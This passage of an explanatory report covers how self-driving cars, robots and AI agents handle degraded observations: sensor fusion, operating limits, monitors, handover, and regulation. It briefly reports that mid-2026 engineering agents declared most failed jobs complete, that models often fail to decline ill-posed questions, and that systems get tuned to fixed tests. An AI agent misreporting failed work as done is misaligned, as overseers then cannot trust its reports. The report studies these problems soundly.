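The first two conditions hold for a controller that brakes for whichever object requires the most braking, and for a planner that chooses among fixed paths by the worst obstacle on each. A planner that adds up many small risks could violate them. The other two conditions hold only approximately on real images, and the software doesn't check them while the car is driving. When the researchers artificially made both of these hold, agreement rose to 99.7–99.9%.

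Even a method that matched the full-resolution detector perfectly would reproduce its mistakes. Judged against human labels, the car braked in only 52–82% of the episodes that required braking when it used that detector, and in 49–78% when it used the selective method. But needless braking was less frequent with the selective method. In a simulator where the car acted on its decisions, it braked hard without need 3.1 times per run with the selective method and 4.0 times with the full-resolution detector. It also had two preventable collisions in 465 runs with the selective method, compared with five with the full-resolution detector, but these are too few collisions to show a difference between the two.

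This method recovers an avoidable loss, since the camera has already recorded the detail. In thick fog, the camera doesn't record that detail, so cropping the image can't recover it.

### Adding a different kind of sensor

If the camera hasn't recorded a detail, better software can't reduce the resulting loss, but another sensor may. In the earlier glare example, the agent had to slow down because, with its camera blinded, there was a 0.9% chance of a stopped car. A second sensor could help if it is unaffected by glare and as good as the camera is in clear air. If that sensor also detects nothing, the probability falls to about 0.05%, and the agent can safely hold its speed.

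When data from one real sensor gets worse, another sensor can partly make up for it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion for 3D Object Detection*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) blurred parts of the camera images and randomly removed lidar points, without retraining the detector. The table gives the detector's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Sensors in use | Clean | Camera occluded | Lidar occluded |
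|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 35.6 | 20.9 | – |
| Lidar only | 64.7 | – | 34.1 |
| Both | 68.5 | 65.7 | 50.1 |

With both sensors in use, occluding the camera barely reduced performance. Occluding the lidar reduced it much more, but the two sensors together still performed better than a clean camera alone. However, the test favours redundancy because only one sensor failed at a time, whereas fog and snow can weaken both.

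Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, used recordings from real bad weather to test the effect of adding a camera to two detectors that already combined lidar and radar. The camera helped in normal weather, but in bad weather it brought little benefit and sometimes lowered accuracy, because snow or rain on the lens added misleading features. Adding a sensor can therefore make a detector less accurate if the detector weights it badly.

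One way to cope with an obscured camera is to estimate how reliable each part of its image is. Each training image is labelled as clean, mixed or fully obscured, and the clean and fully obscured ones are used to learn when the camera's features match what lidar and radar find at the same spot. A small network then learns to predict a reliability R, between 0 and 1, for each part of the image from the camera alone. The detector multiplies the camera's features by 0.2 + 0.8R, so a completely unreliable patch keeps a fifth of its weight. This raised accuracy by up to 7.4 points over lidar and radar alone. When the network had no labels and learned R only from whether detection succeeded, using R could make detection worse.

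An attacker can also exploit a badly weighted sensor. Zhou and Wu (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, attacked five systems that combine camera and radar and found that combining sensors does not by itself make a system robust. They recommend estimating each sensor's reliability and checking the sensors against each other, much as Boeing's revised software compares two angle readings.

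A second sensor also requires more hardware and computing, and it must be aligned with the first. If the camera and lidar are slightly out of line, the software compares the wrong points, so Park and colleagues have it search a small window around each point for the best match.

### What no training can restore

Training can teach an agent how often people step out from behind parked vans, and so whether slowing down is worthwhile, but the agent can't learn from training whether someone is behind a particular van now.

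Training on images so distorted that they hide the object can do harm. A method like RobustVLA rewards the agent for producing the original action however poor the image is. If the agent can't see the object at all, it can earn that reward only by guessing where the object usually is, as some robot arms already do. Developers should therefore check that a person can still find the right action from the training images as well as the test images. Where nobody can, they should train the agent to stop or hand over control.

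## Setting operating limits and detecting degraded input in use

An agent that has learned to stop or hand over control still needs a rule for when to do it. For the warehouse robot, the rule might be "don't work in a hall where visibility is below 20 metres". Testers can derive that number from a degradation curve, but getting the robot to detect that visibility has fallen below the limit is often harder.

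### From a curve to a limit

Suppose a failed job costs nine times what a completed job earns, so the robot has to complete at least 90% of its jobs to be worth running. In this invented example, a tester runs 400 jobs at each of five visibility levels, with these results.

| Visibility | Jobs completed | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 98% | 96.1% |
| 20 m | 96% | 93.6% |
| 15 m | 94% | 91.2% |
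| 12.5 m | 85% | 81.2% |
| 10 m | 78% | 73.7% |

If the tester had tried only 30, 20 and 10 metres, the lowest defensible limit would be 20, because performance could fall below 90% anywhere between 20 and 10. A straight line between those two results would cross 90% at about 17 metres, but nothing in the data supports a straight line. The runs at 15 metres lower the limit to 15, and those at 12.5 show that it could not go much lower. By the same reasoning, the three cruise controllers that coped with losing detection 11% of the time but failed at 43% would need a limit of 11%.

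The limit also depends on the number of trials. With 100 jobs instead of 400 at 15 metres, the interval would begin at 87.5%, and the limit would go back up to 20 metres.

The limit also needs a margin, because visibility may be worse than the robot's gauge indicates. Suppose that the gauge can be off by 2 metres, that dust can cut visibility by 1 metre per second, and that the robot takes 3 seconds to notice and stop. Then

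operating limit = 15 + 2 + (1 × 3) = 20 metres

This margin covers only the errors that went into it, so it doesn't allow for any difference between simulated dust and real dust.

Collisions need a limit of their own, and trials alone can rarely supply it. Showing with 95% confidence that the robot has fewer than one collision in 10,000 jobs takes about 30,000 collision-free jobs at every visibility. Engineers can instead start from the distance a vehicle needs to stop. If a car reliably detects people out to a distance *d*, reacts in a time *t* and brakes at a rate *a*, its speed *v* has to satisfy

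v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², a car that detects people out to 30 metres can drive at up to 58 kilometres an hour and still stop in time. If fog halves that distance, the limit drops to 39. An operating limit can therefore be a speed that changes with the conditions, which is more useful than a ban on driving in fog.

### Noticing that the view is poor

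A robot can only apply a visibility limit in metres if it can measure visibility. One cheap way to check is to put a painted board 20 metres down each aisle. If the camera can't find the board, either visibility is below the limit or something, such as a parked forklift, is blocking the view, and the robot should be careful in both cases. Software can also check the age of each image from its timestamp. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers systems that drive a car along a motorway lane without the driver's attention. It requires a successful self-check and suitable environmental conditions before the system can switch on. If the system later fails a self-check or conditions become unsuitable, it normally has to ask the driver to take over.

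Comparing two sensors, as Boeing's revised software does, can expose a fault that neither could detect alone. The comparison doesn't show which sensor is wrong, and it misses the fault when both are wrong in the same way.

A third kind of monitor looks for inputs unlike those in training. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2018) set the threshold so that a monitor wrongly flagged 5% of familiar photographs. In one test, an earlier method then caught 65.3% of unfamiliar photographs and the paper's new method caught 95.7%. The unfamiliar photographs were not degraded, so these rates may not apply to fog. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and colleagues, 2020) tested a monitor for self-driving cars that reconstructs each camera image and raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. In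 a simulator with unfamiliar driving conditions, it predicted 77% of the car's failures, up to six seconds ahead. Both results are years old, and a developer should measure these rates on their own system.

An agent can also predict its next observation and check how far off the prediction was. Suppose the robot's errors in predicting its distance to a wall follow a bell curve, and an error of at least three standard deviations sets off an alarm. A healthy sensor will trigger the alarm on 0.27% of readings, or about once every 37 seconds at ten readings a second. If the software waits for two such errors in a row, and the errors are independent, false alarms come about once every four hours. Waiting for the second error delays the alarm by a tenth of a second. This monitor misses a fault that develops slowly enough for the predictions to adjust to it, and a frozen image while the robot is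 standing still.

None of these monitors would react to a person behind a parked van, because the image is sharp, familiar and easy to predict. For that case, the car needs a rule to slow down near parked vans.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a car's view is degraded for 1% of its driving time. Its monitor detects 95% of that time and raises a false alarm during 2% of the rest. In 10,000 minutes of driving, the view is degraded for 100 minutes, and the monitor detects 95 of them. It also raises a false alarm in 198 of the 9,900 clear minutes. The view is therefore degraded in only 95 of the 293 minutes with an alarm, or 32%.

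This happens because clear minutes are much more common than dusty ones. For 90% of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.11%. In a hall that is dusty a fifth of the time, 92% of the same monitor's alarms would be true with the false-alarm rate still at 2%. At the rates Liang and colleagues measured, only about one alarm in six would be true if 1% of images were unfamiliar.

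A monitor whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful if responding to a false alarm does little harm. There are about two false alarms for each true one, so a response is worthwhile if it prevents a little more than twice as much harm in a degraded minute as it causes in a clear one. Easing off the accelerator easily meets that test, but stopping on a motorway may not. If the car keeps asking its driver for help unnecessarily, the driver may stop taking the requests seriously.

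The car can therefore slow down at the first alarm and use the extra time to check again. If a second monitor has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first one's, the probability of a degraded view rises from 32% after one alarm to 96% after both.

### Slowing, stopping and handing over

| Response | Time it takes | What the agent still has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | About 2 seconds from 58 to 39 km/h, at 3 m/s² | How close the traffic behind is |
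| Stop | About 4 seconds from 60 km/h, at 4 m/s² | Where stopping is safe |
| Hand over to a person | Often 10 seconds or more | Whether the person is ready |
| Ask a question | Seconds to hours | Which fact is missing, and who knows it |
| Decline the task | None, if it hasn't started | Whether conditions are within the limits |

Even a safe stop requires information about the surroundings. The Cruise car in San Francisco pulled over as a precaution without tracking the woman underneath it. A robot can halt where it is, but a car that halts in a fast lane because of glare becomes a stationary obstacle for drivers facing the same glare.

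People also need longer to understand a traffic situation than to grab the wheel. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked drivers in a simulator to take back control without time pressure, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan. The placements improved with longer viewing until about 7 to 12 seconds, while estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. These people had nothing to do but watch the screen, so a driver who looks up from a phone may well need longer.

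Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) and found that drivers responded sooner to take-over requests that included a sound or a vibration than to those that were only visual. That is a reason to question Tesla's removal of the chime from its "FSD Degraded" alert.

When a car demands that its driver take over, UNECE Regulation No 157 requires an optical signal plus a sound or vibration. The demand must escalate within 4 seconds and include a vibration or similar physical cue unless the car is standing still. If the driver doesn't respond, the car stops itself, but it normally may not begin to do so until 10 seconds after the demand. At 60 kilometres an hour, it covers 167 metres in that time. The car therefore has to keep driving safely after detecting that its view is inadequate, and the obvious way to do that is to slow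 down. Handing over can end a drive in poor conditions, but it is too slow to deal with an obstacle that is already close.

### Asking and declining

A language-model agent usually has time to check its facts before it acts. If it is about to buy a non-refundable ticket and its seat count is an hour old, it can call the tool again. If only the user knows the missing fact, it can ask. Suppose a question takes $1 worth of the user's time and a wrong ticket costs $300. The agent should then ask unless it is at least 99.7% sure the ticket is right. Few agents can judge their own reliability that finely, so it is safer to require the agent to always confirm every fact that an irreversible step depends on before taking that step.

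Agents are not good at this by default. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko and colleagues gave 20 language models questions they should have declined to answer as posed, such as ones with missing details or false premises. Extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at declining, on average. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025) found that models struggled to tell vague instructions from complete ones, although they did much better on vague tasks when they asked the user questions. Both papers tested models from 2025 or earlier, but the engineering agents of mid-2026 still declared most of their failed jobs complete, so agents still tend to carry on when they shouldn't.

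The program that runs the agent can do part of the checking without relying on the model to detect problems. It can compare the number of rows in a reply with the total the tool reports, reject data older than a set age, and block a payment until a second call returns the same price.

### What the rules require

A camera blinded by the sun is working as designed, but the design isn't good enough for the conditions. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind. Under it, the developer looks for conditions, such as low sun, that could trigger a dangerous response, tests how the system behaves in them, and searches for others that nobody has thought of. The developer then argues that the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria the developer sets. The standard is voluntary and doesn't specify a fog density or a pass mark.

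The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, lists heavy rain and "low sunlight glaring cameras" among the critical scenarios for assessing a system. It also requires "operational safety", which covers hazards from missed detections, fog, rain, shadows and sunlight when nothing in the system has failed. The manufacturer has to describe the conditions it designed the system for and how the vehicle stays safe outside those conditions. A vehicle with a driver's seat may switch between automated and manual driving only at a standstill, and remote staff may not drive it, so the vehicle has to slow down or stop by itself.

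In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two versions, one binding on the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, and the other a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Both require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must show this in a *safety case*, a documented argument with supporting evidence. Regulators audit the manufacturer's choice of scenarios to check that they cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

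The binding version, Regulation No 185, was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. UN guidance on applying the rules was still under revision in September, according to session records on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. China has published its own mandatory standard, which GlobalAutoRegs reports will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

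These rules for automated driving don't cover driver assistance such as Tesla's FSD. That falls under a separate UN rule, published on EUR-Lex, under which the driver remains responsible for control throughout.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to many kinds of agent but covers observations in much less detail. As adopted in 2024, it requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and to come with a statement of their accuracy. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain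 regulated products.

An agent that ranks job applicants from CVs cut off after two pages would fall under Article 15 from the first of those dates. The car and the warehouse robot would not fall under it directly, because the Act leaves some products, including cars, mostly to their own sector's law. The amending law added machinery to that group, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

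| Rule | Evidence under poor observations | Who chooses the test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No 157 | Required: a measured detection range, and a plan for conditions that shorten it | The regulator for the range test, otherwise mostly the manufacturer |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Required: rain, fog and low sun named | Both: the rules include tests, and the manufacturer adds scenarios |
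| UN Regulation No 185 | Required where the conditions are foreseeable | Mostly the manufacturer, subject to audit |
| ISO 21448 | Central to the standard, which is voluntary | The developer |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Implied by "resilient", with no conditions named | The developer, until standards exist |

### Should regulators fix the test?

Regulation No 157 is an example of a fixed requirement. The 2021 version, written for speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, requires the manufacturer to declare how far ahead the car can detect other road users. The distance must be at least 46 metres, and an independent technical service must confirm it in a test. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 60 kilometres an hour needs about 35 metres to stop, which leaves 11 metres, or 0.7 seconds, to react. A similar test in fog and low sun would make it possible to compare two manufacturers' cars in those conditions.

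By contrast, the new UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would also let each manufacturer explain how it applies the careful-driver standard, with no approach presumed better than another. Two manufacturers could then both claim to have met the standard in fog, even if one compared its car with a driver who had slowed to 40 kilometres an hour and the other with a driver who hadn't slowed at all.

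Some of the pressure for firmer criteria comes from the industry. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers in the United States, told NHTSA that the careful-driver standard has no measurable baseline and that the draft rules don't define "sufficient" validation. It asked for objective, scenario-based metrics, but wanted manufacturers to be free to choose how to meet them. It also objected to a flat requirement that the system "shall not cause collisions", citing obscured sensors as an inherent limitation. The sensor limitation is real, but a car that detects an obscured sensor can slow down, so it is better to set an operating limit for that condition than to excuse the collision.

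Developers would tune their systems to a fixed test, as critics of such tests usually point out, and some might cheat. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the laboratory emissions test and ran cleanly only during it, as US regulators revealed in 2015. Even honest tuning can make the results misleading, for example when robot arms are trained on the same distortions that the test uses.

Regulators can limit tuning to the test by publishing the kinds of fault and the pass mark but choosing the severities, locations and combinations at random for each test. They can also measure tuning by comparing a car's results on published scenarios and equally difficult secret ones. If it passes 96% of the published scenarios and 82% of the secret ones, tuning probably explains most of the 14-point gap. A safety case would still be necessary for conditions that no test includes. But without a common test,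 manufacturers decide how thick the fog is in their own tests, and they have an obvious interest in keeping it thin.
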